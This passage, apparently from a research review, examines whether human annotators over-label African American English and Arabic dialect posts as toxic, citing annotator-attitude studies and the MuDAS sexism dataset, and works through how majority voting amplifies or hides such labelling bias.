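To look for disapproval, researchers have to measure what annotators believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did this in two studies of people in the United States, reported in *Annotators with Attitudes*. To measure racist beliefs, they asked, for example, whether racial minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. They also measured traditionalism (the importance of obedience, self-restraint and customs), linguistic purism (dislike of "improper" English) and support for free speech even when it offends. They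 expected white and conservative annotators, and those with high scores for racist beliefs, traditionalism or purism, to give AAE higher toxicity ratings.

In the first study, 641 people each rated the same 15 posts. The researchers chose five posts in AAE, five vulgar posts and five anti-Black posts, with no post in more than one category. Participants rated how offensive each post was to them and how offensive it could be to anyone, and the researchers averaged these two ratings into one score. Participants also rated how racist each post was. Of the participants, 85% were white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative.

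The AAE posts were mild. One said there "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off", and another mentioned buying flowers and a gift card for "YA BIHH". The researchers classed the second as not vulgar, although "bihh" looks like a respelling of "bitch". If it is, an annotator who did not recognise the spelling might have found the post milder than an AAE speaker would.

The second study was closer to how people build a real dataset. Its 173 participants rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE according to Blodgett's detector. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. This time the AAE posts could contain swearwords and reclaimed slurs. Because participants rated different numbers of posts, the researchers used a mixed-effects model:

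y<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + βx<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here y<sub>ij</sub> is the rating that person *j* gave post *i*, x<sub>j</sub> is their attitude score or identity, u<sub>j</sub> is their general tendency to rate high or low, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β estimates how much ratings change with x<sub>j</sub>.

The table shows the results for AAE posts. A dash means no significant association, and an asterisk marks a result that narrowly missed significance (p between 0.05 and 0.075).

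| Participant's characteristic | 15 posts: offensive (*r*) | 15 posts: racist (*r*) | 571 posts: offensive (β) | 571 posts: racist (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | – | 0.089 | 0.133* | – |
| Conservative politics | – | 0.076* | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Traditionalism | – | – | 0.137 | 0.110* |
| Support for free offensive speech | – | – | – | 0.217 |
| Linguistic purism | – | – | – | – |
| Race (Black or white) | – | – | – | – |

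Empathy, altruism, gender and belief in the harm of hate speech also showed no significant association with ratings of AAE in either study.

The correlation of 0.089 is tiny. Racist beliefs account for only about 0.8% of the variation in participants' ratings of how racist the AAE posts were. It could also be a chance result. The researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons, because they corrected only the associations they had not predicted. They had predicted ten associations, five for each of two ratings. If none of the ten existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one came out significant.

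The link with racist beliefs was also inconsistent between the two studies. In the first study, it appeared for ratings of racism but not of offensiveness. In the second, it nearly reached significance for offensiveness and was absent for racism. The paper's abstract states that people with high scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, which is a confident summary of mixed results.

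The ratings of anti-Black posts are a better argument for disapproval. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs rated those posts as much less racist (*r* = −0.574) and AAE posts as slightly more racist. Someone who was only strict about language would give both kinds of post higher ratings. The pattern fits hostility or indifference towards Black people better, although the correlation for AAE posts is very weak. Sap and colleagues suggest that some participants may have treated any sign of Black identity as bringing up race, and hence as racist.

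Dislike of swearing could also explain the political results. In the first study, vulgar posts offended conservatives (*r* = 0.171) and traditionalists (*r* = 0.252) more than other people, but the AAE posts, which were meant to be free of swearing, did not. In the second study, the AAE posts could contain swearwords, and conservatives and traditionalists did find them more offensive than other people did. They may have been reacting to the profanity rather than to AAE itself.

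Swearing explains the ratings of racism less well, since no attitude in the first study was linked to rating vulgar posts as racist. The word "n*gga" may partly explain these ratings. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts containing it as markedly more racist than other participants did (β = 0.465). This could reflect disapproval of Black speakers or a belief that the word is a slur no matter who uses it.

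These studies could also have underestimated the role of prejudice. Most participants in the first study had low scores for racist beliefs, which makes any correlation with those beliefs harder to detect, and people may not report such beliefs honestly. The findings are also specific to the United States, whereas Davidson and colleagues note that workers who labeled Founta's tweets were in Venezuela, so American politics may have little to do with their ratings. Davidson and colleagues also say the dataset's creators did not consider the more basic question of whether these workers understood enough English, let alone AAE.

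### Did Black and white annotators differ?

Black and white participants in *Annotators with Attitudes* did not differ significantly in how offensive or how racist they found AAE posts, in either study. In the first study, the difference in offensiveness ratings was 0.14 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with p above 0.1. Only about 83 of the participants were Black, so the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.23. A large difference is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

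In an exploratory comparison, participants as a whole rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the vulgar posts (*d* = 0.19), though less offensive. The difference in racism ratings was significant only among white people and among liberals. It may not have been significant among Black people and conservatives partly because there were fewer of them. Still, the liberals' ratings do not fit the idea that only conservatives read racism into AAE.

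Larger studies of other texts have also found small average differences by race. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), an African American group and a control group with no African American or LGBTQ raters rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. Each comment received five ratings from each group. The control group's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.986 times those of the African American group, not a significant difference (p = 0.132). The control group was slightly more likely to see insults, and less likely to see identity attacks, profanity and threats.

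Averages can conceal disagreement over particular comments. The mean toxicity ratings of African American and control raters differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments. All five control raters marked the sarcastic remark "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" as toxic, and none of the five African American raters did. The reverse happened with a comment that pointedly mentioned a Black killer and white victims. Such disagreements ran in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages.

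Goyal and colleagues chose comments that mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people, plus neutral comments for comparison, and did not select for AAE. Their raters had to score at least 75% on a screening test with explanations, and the vendor hired those with the best scores. This probably made the two groups more alike, because everyone had first learned to apply the same definition.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results for hate speech in general. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports mean scores of 0.07 from white annotators and 0.03 from non-white annotators in a large corpus, with standard deviations of about 2.3. *Who and What?* (2026) analyzed two rating datasets and found that no annotator characteristic had a lasting effect on its own, though age and political ideology mattered in combination. Most of the effects that remained came from features of the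 text, such as slurs and vulgar words.

None of this settles whether misunderstanding is a cause, because race is a poor measure of whether someone knows AAE. If two thirds of the Black annotators in a study and one third of the white annotators knew AAE, a comparison by race would show only a third of the difference that familiarity makes.

### Speakers and non-speakers

Direct comparisons of AAE speakers and non-speakers appear to be scarce, and the closest one concerns emotion rather than toxicity. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues recruited three African American speakers of AAE and nine non-speakers. The annotators marked each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of which had many AAE features.

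Non-speakers saw more disgust than speakers did in the tweets with many AAE features, as we would expect from either misunderstanding or disapproval. But speakers saw more of every other emotion, including anger, so the study doesn't clearly support the idea that non-speakers read AAE as angrier. If anger were a proxy for toxicity, speakers would have given the higher toxicity ratings, but an angry tweet need not be toxic.

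Dorn and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how strongly AAE features predicted each annotator's labels. The n-word had an average coefficient of 0.29 for non-speakers of AAE and 0.17 for speakers. Constructions such as "his ass" averaged 0.21 for non-speakers and 0.17 for speakers. The strongest feature for speakers was "done" as a marker of completed action, as in "she done left already", at 0.29. It seems that non-speakers relied more on words that resemble profanity, while speakers could also use the grammar.

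Three speakers are too few to represent a community, and four of the twelve annotators co-wrote the paper. The averages also include only statistically significant coefficients, which tends to exaggerate them. In-group annotators can differ widely even when they share a dialect. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, three native speakers of one dialect labelled the same comments, and the share each marked as sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%.

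Recent researchers have begun to record familiarity with AAE. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) limited the AAE part of its study of language models to participants who used the variety often, felt confident they understood it and were at least somewhat likely to use phrases like the examples they saw. The annotation guidelines in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) include questions about whether annotators speak AAE and how well they know it in writing and on social media. Another question is whether a tweet contains words that look toxic even though its overall meaning is not. Asking both speakers and non-speakers that last question would test directly for misunderstanding.

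In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators mostly disagreed that AAE texts could be construed as offensive coming from a chatbot. The paper has no ratings from people who don't know AAE, so it cannot show whether they would have judged the same texts more harshly.

### What local knowledge changes

Evidence about missing context comes mainly from research on gang violence. For *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), social work students labeled tweets with images from Chicago, and community experts reviewed some of the cases where the two groups disagreed. The most common reason was that the experts recognised someone in the picture, knew the person's reputation or gang, or knew whether the person had been killed or imprisoned.

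This knowledge helped the experts dismiss some false alarms and notice threats that outsiders miss. The students considered a raised middle finger disrespectful, while the experts considered it neutral. But when the experts recognised hand signs that insulted a specific gang, they judged the post more aggressive.

Text alone can be just as ambiguous. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) examined 329 tweets labeled as aggressive, written in language specific to one community. Experts with local knowledge could point to words that justified the label in 274 of them, but in the other 55 (17%) the label depended on context. Even these experts considered 39 of the labels (12%) controversial, because they sometimes read a tweet as non-aggressive after it had been labeled aggressive.

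These projects studied aggression in an unusual setting, and a general toxicity dataset will contain fewer coded threats. But they do show why hiring in-group annotators might not be enough, since a fluent AAE speaker still cannot know whether two strangers on Twitter are friends.

### Which cause has support

Lack of information is the best-supported explanation, because annotators' ratings fell when the priming experiment changed what they knew. It is unknown how much of the fall came from learning what words mean in AAE, from learning about the author, or from wanting to give the expected answer. The Chicago research adds support for missing context, which could help explain why Black and white annotators gave similar ratings. Misunderstanding is very plausible, given how many people misread "She bin married" in Rickford's test, but the evidence for it from ratings is indirect and comes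 mostly from a small study of emotion.

There is also some evidence that disapproval raises ratings, though less than the abstract of *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests. Conservative and traditionalist annotators gave AAE posts higher ratings when those posts could contain swearing. The link between racist beliefs and higher ratings is small and inconsistent. Neither study compared AAE posts with the same messages in SAE, so their associations can't be used to measure how much the labels are biased.

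*Annotators with Attitudes* found no clear difference by race in ratings of AAE. The simplest explanation, that white annotators overrate the toxicity of AAE and Black annotators do not, therefore has the least support. A dataset maker who recruited more Black annotators without asking whether they knew AAE, and still showed them isolated tweets, would have little reason to expect very different average ratings.

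## Labels for other non-standard varieties

If annotators overrate the toxicity of AAE partly because they don't understand it, the same should happen wherever people judge a variety they don't speak. Arabic offers the best test. Its more than 420 million native speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and read it in newspapers, but in conversation and on social media they mostly use the dialect of their own country. Moroccans and Egyptians understand each other's dialects about as well as Spanish and Romanian speakers understand each other's languages, according to *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022). A native speaker of Arabic may therefore be a poor judge of a comment from another country. Yet *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, reports that many of them describe their annotators as native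 Arabic speakers without naming a dialect.

### Annotators in Morocco and posts from elsewhere

Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, sampled about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco had already labelled the posts for hate speech. Bergman and Diab had experts with native fluency in each country's Arabic mark its posts as "delete" or "ignore". They treated the experts' answers as correct and estimated how strict the annotators in Morocco had been with each country's posts.

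Their estimate uses signal detection theory, which assumes that each post gives an annotator an impression of how hateful it is, and that the annotator deletes it if the impression exceeds a threshold *t*. The impressions made by harmless posts form one bell curve, and those made by hateful posts form another, higher up the scale. In the simplest version, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, their centres are a distance *d* apart, and *t* counts from the centre of the harmless curve. Then

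share of harmless posts deleted = 1 − Φ(*t*)

share of hateful posts missed = Φ(*t* − *d*)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A higher threshold means a more lenient annotator.

The annotators in Morocco were significantly more lenient with Moroccan posts than with posts from every other country except Saudi Arabia. They also agreed with the experts most often on Moroccan posts (87%). Bergman and Diab offer two explanations. People who understand a post are more likely to notice that it is sarcastic or idiomatic, and annotators may also give members of their own group the benefit of the doubt.

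A low threshold fits both explanations, as three invented annotators show.

| Annotator | *d* | *t* | Harmless posts deleted | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the dialect | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Understands it but is stricter | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Understands it poorly | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |

The strict annotator and the one with poor understanding delete the same share of harmless posts, but the second also leaves up more hateful posts. Bergman and Diab published relative thresholds rather than these two error rates, so their results don't show which explanation is right or how many harmless posts the annotators marked for deletion.

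The Saudi exception may be due to a small sample. The experts judged that 74% of the Arabic posts in the Saudi sample were not Saudi, and removing them left far fewer posts than for any other country, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Standard Arabic, which annotators in Morocco can read, made up 31% of the Saudi data, but this seems a weaker explanation because it also made up 27% of the Algerian data, and Algeria was not an exception.

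This is the closest parallel to the claim about AAE, except that the annotators were lenient with Moroccan Arabic, which is itself a non-standard variety. Their strictness seems to have depended on whether the dialect was their own rather than on its prestige. Bergman and Diab did not compare dialect posts with the same messages in Modern Standard Arabic, so the study doesn't measure label bias relative to the standard. The experts' labels were also an imperfect reference, since the experts agreed with each other on only 64% of the Egyptian posts that more than one of them judged.

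### Disagreement rises with dialect

Indirect evidence comes from how often annotators agree. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) used software to score sentences from 0 (Modern Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal) in datasets whose makers had assigned texts to annotators without regard to dialect. In 8 of 12 sets of labels, for tasks such as detecting offence, sarcasm or sentiment, unanimous agreement became clearly less common as the dialect score rose.

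The decline was most consistent among texts that the majority had put in the negative or neutral category, such as "non-offensive". When three annotators choose between two labels, a "non-offensive" majority that is not unanimous means that exactly one annotator voted "offensive". More dialectal comments with a "non-offensive" majority were therefore more likely to have received an "offensive" vote.

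We would expect this pattern if unfamiliarity makes people see offence where there is none. But most of the datasets don't record which dialects the annotators spoke. Keleg and colleagues also point out that people write in dialect about personal matters and in the standard variety about formal ones, which could affect annotators' judgements. The pattern also gives no information about comments that most annotators misread in the same way.

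Annotators can agree on a label without understanding the comment. All three annotators marked one strongly dialectal YouTube comment as hate speech, but it contained the standard Arabic insult "you insect", so they could have done so without following the rest of the sentence. Judging by that insult alone probably gave the right label here, but judging "I saw his ass yesterday" by the word "ass" would give the wrong one, because the word isn't an insult there.

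To find out whether annotators understand a text, researchers need to know what its writer meant. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) asked 22 native Arabic speakers to judge 1,400 sentences whose writers had said whether they were being sarcastic. The annotators generally did best on their own dialect and on Egyptian, which is familiar across the Arab world from the media. There were exceptions, such as speakers of North African dialects, who detected Levantine sarcasm better when they said they didn't know the dialect than when they said they did. The groups were small, with only one annotator from the Gulf. The study also tested sarcasm rather than toxicity, but an annotator who takes a joke literally may mistake a harmless comment for an insult.

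Abu Farha and Magdy also found that Levantine speakers identified only 29% of the Levantine sentences as Levantine. A dataset maker who relies on annotators to identify texts in their own dialect could therefore assign many texts to the wrong people.

### MuDAS, a dataset with matched annotators

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Alaa Bazaid and Arkaitz Zubiaga built MuDAS, a dataset that avoids this mismatch. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments (2,257 in Saudi Arabic, 2,149 in Egyptian and 2,325 in Moroccan), and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not. To avoid collecting mainly explicit abuse, Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos by topic, such as marriage, work or women's dress, instead of searching for slurs. They then used a language model to find likely sexist comments and oversampled those, so the share with a "sexist" majority label (42.3%) does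 not show how common sexism is on YouTube.

Annotators had to be citizens of the country whose dialect they labelled, to have been born there and to live there. These requirements were meant to find people who shared the commenters' culture as well as their language, because views on what is sexist depend on local ideas about men and women. In the first pilot, residence alone was enough. Some participants' labels diverged markedly from everyone else's, including those of a person of another nationality and a national who had been born and was living outside the region. The pilot is a reason for caution in recruiting, but it isn't evidence of over-labelling, because Bazaid and Zubiaga don't say whether these participants marked more or fewer comments as sexist. They also don't say how large the divergence was.

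Nine annotators, two men and one woman for each dialect, labelled the whole dataset. They were aged 20 to 31 and were selected after three pilots. Each was right on at least 95% of hidden test comments with clear answers. They still split on 34.1% of all comments, so matching annotators to a dialect leaves much disagreement about what counts as sexist.

Keleg and colleagues found that disagreement rose with dialect when dataset makers assigned texts to annotators at random. Bazaid and Zubiaga scored their test comments with the same dialect software, but all their annotators spoke the dialect they labeled. They found no significant link, within any of the three dialects, between a comment's score and whether its annotators disagreed. This suggests that the mismatch between an annotator's dialect and the text's causes the extra disagreement, rather than dialect writing itself. The comparison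 is loose, though, because the tasks differed and each MuDAS test set had only 430 to 465 comments.

MuDAS cannot measure the effect of a mismatch directly, because nobody labelled comments in another country's dialect. Saudi annotators might have marked more or fewer of the Moroccan comments as sexist than the Moroccan annotators did. The difference between the 49.2% of Moroccan comments and the 34.5% of Egyptian comments that received a "sexist" majority label could therefore reflect differences in the comments or in the annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have speakers of the other two dialects label a subset of each dialect's comments.

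### How models judged the same comments

If a language model flags too many comments in a dialect, human annotators don't necessarily do the same, and in MuDAS the two clearly differed. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' own definition of sexism and asked it to label the test comments. They also trained two encoders, smaller language models adapted here to classify text. Overall accuracy was similar. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.799, and AraBERT, the better encoder, had 0.771.

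The errors went in opposite directions. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, depending on the test set. Of 89 false alarms that both encoders avoided, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. One was an Egyptian comment that the hijab is obligatory for Muslim women, which none of the three annotators considered sexist. A reader who thinks any rule about women's dress is sexist may agree with the model's label. Bazaid and Zubiaga say they can't tell from their data whether the model was biased against religious content or applied different norms.

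The encoders more often missed sexism that was implicit or had no insulting words. They missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3% to 11%. In one such comment, a pharmacist claimed that spinsters and divorced women take most psychiatric medication.

Dialect does not appear to explain GPT-5.6 Terra's over-flagging. Its error rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher on the most dialectal quarter of comments than on the least dialectal quarter, and many of the comments it wrongly flagged were about the same few topics. A firmer conclusion would require testing the model on the same comments written in Modern Standard Arabic.

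Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained the encoders on soft labels and measured the gap between the predicted share of "sexist" votes, ŝ, and the actual share, *s*, as 2|*s* − ŝ|. For the encoder MARBERT on the combined test set, soft labels reduced the average gap by 0.258 on contested comments but increased it by 0.104 on unanimous ones. About 31% of the comments were contested, so the average gap across all comments fell by only 0.007. The predictions had mostly moved towards the middle of the scale, which brought them closer to the actual share when annotators split but further from it when they agreed. Most other comparisons followed this pattern, but MARBERT's results on Egyptian comments reversed it.

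Research on European dialects also provides more evidence about models than about people. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects with standard German translations. A test of label bias needs matched pairs like these, but the researchers asked ten language models about the writers' traits, not about toxicity. All ten models linked dialect writers with negative traits, such as being uneducated. They also tended to link them with unfriendliness, whereas surveys have found that Germans consider dialect speakers friendly. A model's prejudices may differ from those of local annotators, so its answers can't replace the annotators' answers.

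### English outside the United States

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts with a crossed design, which MuDAS lacks. Each post has five labels, one each from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The dataset includes 600 posts collected specifically from the four countries other than the United States. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite the paper for the finding that people from different countries label the same content differently even when they share a language.

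Differences in labels between annotators from different countries can't be attributed to dialect. A Singaporean and an American may disagree about a post in standard English because only one of them knows the politician or ethnic group it mentions. No study appears to compare human labels for the same messages in standard English and in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), Indian English or Nigerian Pidgin.

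### Harm that outsiders miss

People who don't know a variety can also fail to recognise its insults. Bergman and Diab give the example of "zamel", a common slur in Moroccan Arabic that means a type of singing in Yemen. An annotator from Yemen might miss the Moroccan insult, and one from Morocco might flag a Yemeni post about music. Similarly, a Levantine wish for good health means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic.

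Chamisa (2026), writing for Global Voices, describes the work of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. His queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and many other languages he didn't know. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, but he took it down if many people had reported it.

His decisions therefore depended on the pictures and the number of reports, and hardly at all on what anyone said. Under that rule, a hateful speech stays online if its viewers approve of it, and a harmless video is removed if enough people report it. This account, originally given to the *Christian Science Monitor*, comes from one former moderator and doesn't show how often either error happens. Chamisa also writes that Swahili hate speech goes undetected, but attributes this largely to automated systems trained on English.

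A review of Meta's moderation during the violence of May 2021 found a similar problem. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, by the consultancy BSR, describes both wrongful removals and violating posts that stayed up. BSR found unintentional bias at Meta but no intentional bias. One of the practices it named was routing too few Arabic posts to people who knew the dialect or region.

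More data in African languages is becoming available. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents datasets of posts from X in 15 of these languages. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) describes the posts as labelled "abusive", "hate" or "neutral". To measure how much harm outsiders miss, researchers would need a second set of labels from people who don't know the language. Even that would not test the original claim about AAE, because Yoruba and Amharic are separate languages, not non-standard varieties of another.

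Software has trouble with these languages too. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialised safety filters separate safe from unsafe requests in ten African languages, and nearly half of them scored 53.1% or less (F1). A low score can come from missed harm or from false alarms. The scores also provide no evidence about how people label African-language text, because the native speakers judged the requests in English, as a language model had written them, before Google's software translated them.

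### Which varieties have evidence

The table covers judgements by people only.

| Variety | Harmless text marked as harmful | Harmful text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic dialects | One direct study of annotators in Morocco, with indirect support from disagreement rates | Likely, given words such as "zamel", but unmeasured |
| African languages | Possible under rules like Tsegay's, but unmeasured | A moderator's account, without error rates |
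| Singlish, Indian English, Nigerian Pidgin | No known comparison | No known comparison |
| German dialects | No known comparison | No known comparison |

Arabic dialects are thus the only varieties here with direct evidence of over-labelling, and it comes from outsiders judging another country's dialect. This evidence does not show that every non-standard variety has inflated toxicity labels. There may be little or no inflation when most annotators speak the variety themselves, as Moroccans do when they label Moroccan posts. If most annotators don't speak it, they may miss insults as well as label harmless posts toxic.

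## What majority voting does to a biased set of votes

Annotators probably mark some harmless AAE as toxic, although nobody knows how much. The second of the four claims is that majority voting preserves these errors. Dataset makers use it to remove errors, and it works well for many kinds of error.

### The case for voting

Suppose that a text has a correct label, and that each annotator finds it with probability *q*, whatever the others answer. A majority of three is correct if all three annotators are right or exactly two are, which has probability

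*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

If the probability *q* that each vote is right is 0.7, a majority vote of three annotators is right 78% of the time, of five 84%, and of 101 more than 99.99%. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this improvement, but it requires that errors be independent and that *q* be above one half. If *q* is 0.4, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and of five only 32%, so extra votes make the label worse.

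*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls majority voting a strong baseline, but notes that it assumes annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random. If one annotator accidentally clicks the wrong button, for example, two attentive colleagues will usually outvote them.

The theorem also assumes that a correct label exists. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that if a dataset is meant to survey people's beliefs, reducing them to a single label defeats its purpose. That objection is stronger for a crude joke, which people can reasonably judge differently, than for "I saw his ass yesterday", where an annotator who takes "ass" literally has misunderstood the sentence.

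### When annotators share a misreading

Annotators who don't know an AAE idiom are likely to misread it in the same way, which violates both of Condorcet's conditions. *q* can be below one half on a tweet that contains the idiom. Errors across the dataset are also not independent, because when one annotator gets a tweet wrong, the others probably do too.

In a hypothetical dataset, 10% of the texts contain AAE idioms, and annotators judge those texts correctly only 30% of the time. They judge the other 90% correctly 85% of the time.

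| Votes per text | Wrong labels, all texts | Wrong labels, other texts | Wrong labels, AAE idioms | Share of all errors on AAE idioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 15.0% | 70% | 34% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.1% | 78% | 59% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 2.7% | 84% | 78% |
| Very many | 10.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The extra votes improved the dataset's overall accuracy, even though the labels on the AAE idioms became worse. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy would miss the decline.

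Annotators can agree strongly and still be biased. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found strong agreement (κ above 0.75) and a large bias for some combinations of annotator group and target group, and low agreement with little bias for others.

Instructions can also make annotators err together. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) includes comments from four annotators of a toxicity dataset. One who had no scoring criteria rated their confidence 2 out of 5 because much of the AAE was hard to understand. Another, who had criteria, rated theirs 4 and said that AAE was not really an issue. This annotator explained that the scoring guide for aggression worked word by word, and that a phrase counted as aggressive if some people saw it that way, even if others used it differently. Several annotators who followed such a rule would agree about "his ass" because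 of the rule.

Majority voting assumes that a person's judgements of different texts are independent, but *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that they are often correlated. Someone who misreads an idiom once will probably misread it in every tweet they label.

### How voting changes a gap

Let *p* be the probability that any one vote on a text is "toxic". The formula for three votes works in the same way as before, and for five votes one adds up the chances of exactly three, four and five "toxic" votes:

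three votes: *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

five votes: 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which three or four of the five annotators vote "toxic".

If two groups of texts have slightly different values of *p*, voting multiplies the gap between them by the slope of the formula, which is 6*p*(1 − *p*) for three votes and 30*p*²(1 − *p*)² for five. At *p* = 0.5, these factors are 1.5 and 1.875. Five votes widen small gaps when *p* is between about 0.24 and 0.76 and narrow them outside that range.

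The average ratings from the priming experiment illustrate the effect of majority voting if we treat them as rates of "toxic" votes. For "offensive to anyone", workers who saw only the tweet averaged 0.55, and those told its dialect averaged 0.44. Taking the majority of five votes changes these rates to about 0.59 and 0.39, so the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.20. For "offensive to you", the unprimed average of 0.33 falls to about 0.20.

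Majority voting raises rates that are already above one half and lowers those below it. It can greatly enlarge a bias when the rates are near one half and hide it when they are well below.

| | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming experiment, single votes | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Same, majority of five | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Invented mild tweets, single votes | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
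| Same, majority of five | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Invented insults, single votes | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Same, majority of five | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.06 |

For the mild tweets, whether voting reduces the bias depends on how it is measured. The gap between the two groups' error rates falls to a quarter of its size, but the higher rate goes from 3 times the lower one to 23 times. Voting removes most of the wrong labels, and nearly all of those that remain are in the group with the higher rate.

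### If texts differ in how contested they are

These calculations assume independent votes and the same *p* for every text in a group. In real data, *p* varies between tweets. If it were the same for all of them, κ would be about 0, but in the priming study κ was 0.48 for "offensive to anyone".

Differences between tweets strongly affect the result of the vote. Suppose annotators label half of the AAE tweets toxic at a rate of 0.9 and the other half at a rate of 0.2. The average is still 0.55, and κ would be about 0.49, close to the published figure. If learning the dialect lowers both rates by 0.11, majorities of five would label 52% of the tweets toxic before priming and 47% after it. The gap would be 0.05, less than half the 0.11 gap in individual votes.

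Majority voting enlarges a bias mainly on tweets where annotators are almost evenly divided. Whether it enlarged the average bias in a particular dataset depends on how many such tweets the dataset contains, which can't be determined from an average rating.

The annotators on a panel may also resemble each other, for example because one agency recruited them all in the same town. If they always agreed, five votes would carry no more information than one, and majority voting would not change the gap.

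The formulas also apply only when there are two possible answers. Davidson's annotators had three to choose from, so a tweet's three votes could all differ and end in a tie. If the answers had probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, this would happen 19% of the time. Dropping ties, as Sap and colleagues did in 2019, removes some of the most contested tweets.

### When few annotators speak the variety

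Averages also hide who casts the votes. Suppose that in-group annotators mark a harmless AAE tweet as toxic 20% of the time and other annotators 60% of the time. The in-group rate is above zero because speakers of a variety disagree too, as the Arabic annotators in *What Majority Labels Hide* did on a third of comments. Suppose also that 10% of the annotator pool is in-group. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator votes "toxic" is then

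0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56

and a majority of three labels the tweet toxic 59% of the time. If all three were in-group annotators, this would happen 10% of the time.

| In-group annotators on a panel of three | How often this panel occurs | Chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | 65% |
| 1 | 24.3% | 46% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |

Larger panels don't solve this. Fewer than 1% of random five-person panels would have an in-group majority, and 59% would have no in-group member. The chance of a toxic label would rise to 61%, because the overall rate of toxic votes is above one half. In this example, extra votes help only when in-group annotators make up more than 25% of the pool.

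Most of the error in the example exists before anyone combines the votes. The soft label would average 0.56 instead of 0.20, and the majority rule adds only three percentage points to that. But voting would have halved the error of an all in-group panel, from 20% to 10%, so it widens the difference between the two pools from 36 points to 49.

A 10% share of AAE speakers is plausible for a general American pool. In the first study in Sap and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes*, 13% of participants were Black, and not all Black Americans speak AAE. The rates of 20% and 60% are invented, and the real difference between speakers and non-speakers could be much smaller.

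### What a published label leaves out

A wrong majority label does less damage if researchers can still see the votes behind it. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) cites Founta's dataset as an example of the most common practice, which is to publish only the combined label. Davidson's team published how many votes each category received. A few other datasets include each annotator's answers, and fewer still describe the annotators' backgrounds.

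The majority rule makes errors permanent in Founta's data, because users of the published dataset cannot recover the dissenting votes. Researchers using Davidson's data can find the contested tweets, but they cannot learn whether the dissenters knew AAE.

### Whose votes disappear

Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured how well majority labels represent the people who voted. In three datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they calculated the agreement (κ) between each annotator's answers and the majority labels for the same texts. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a κ below 0.3. In the sentiment data, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement.

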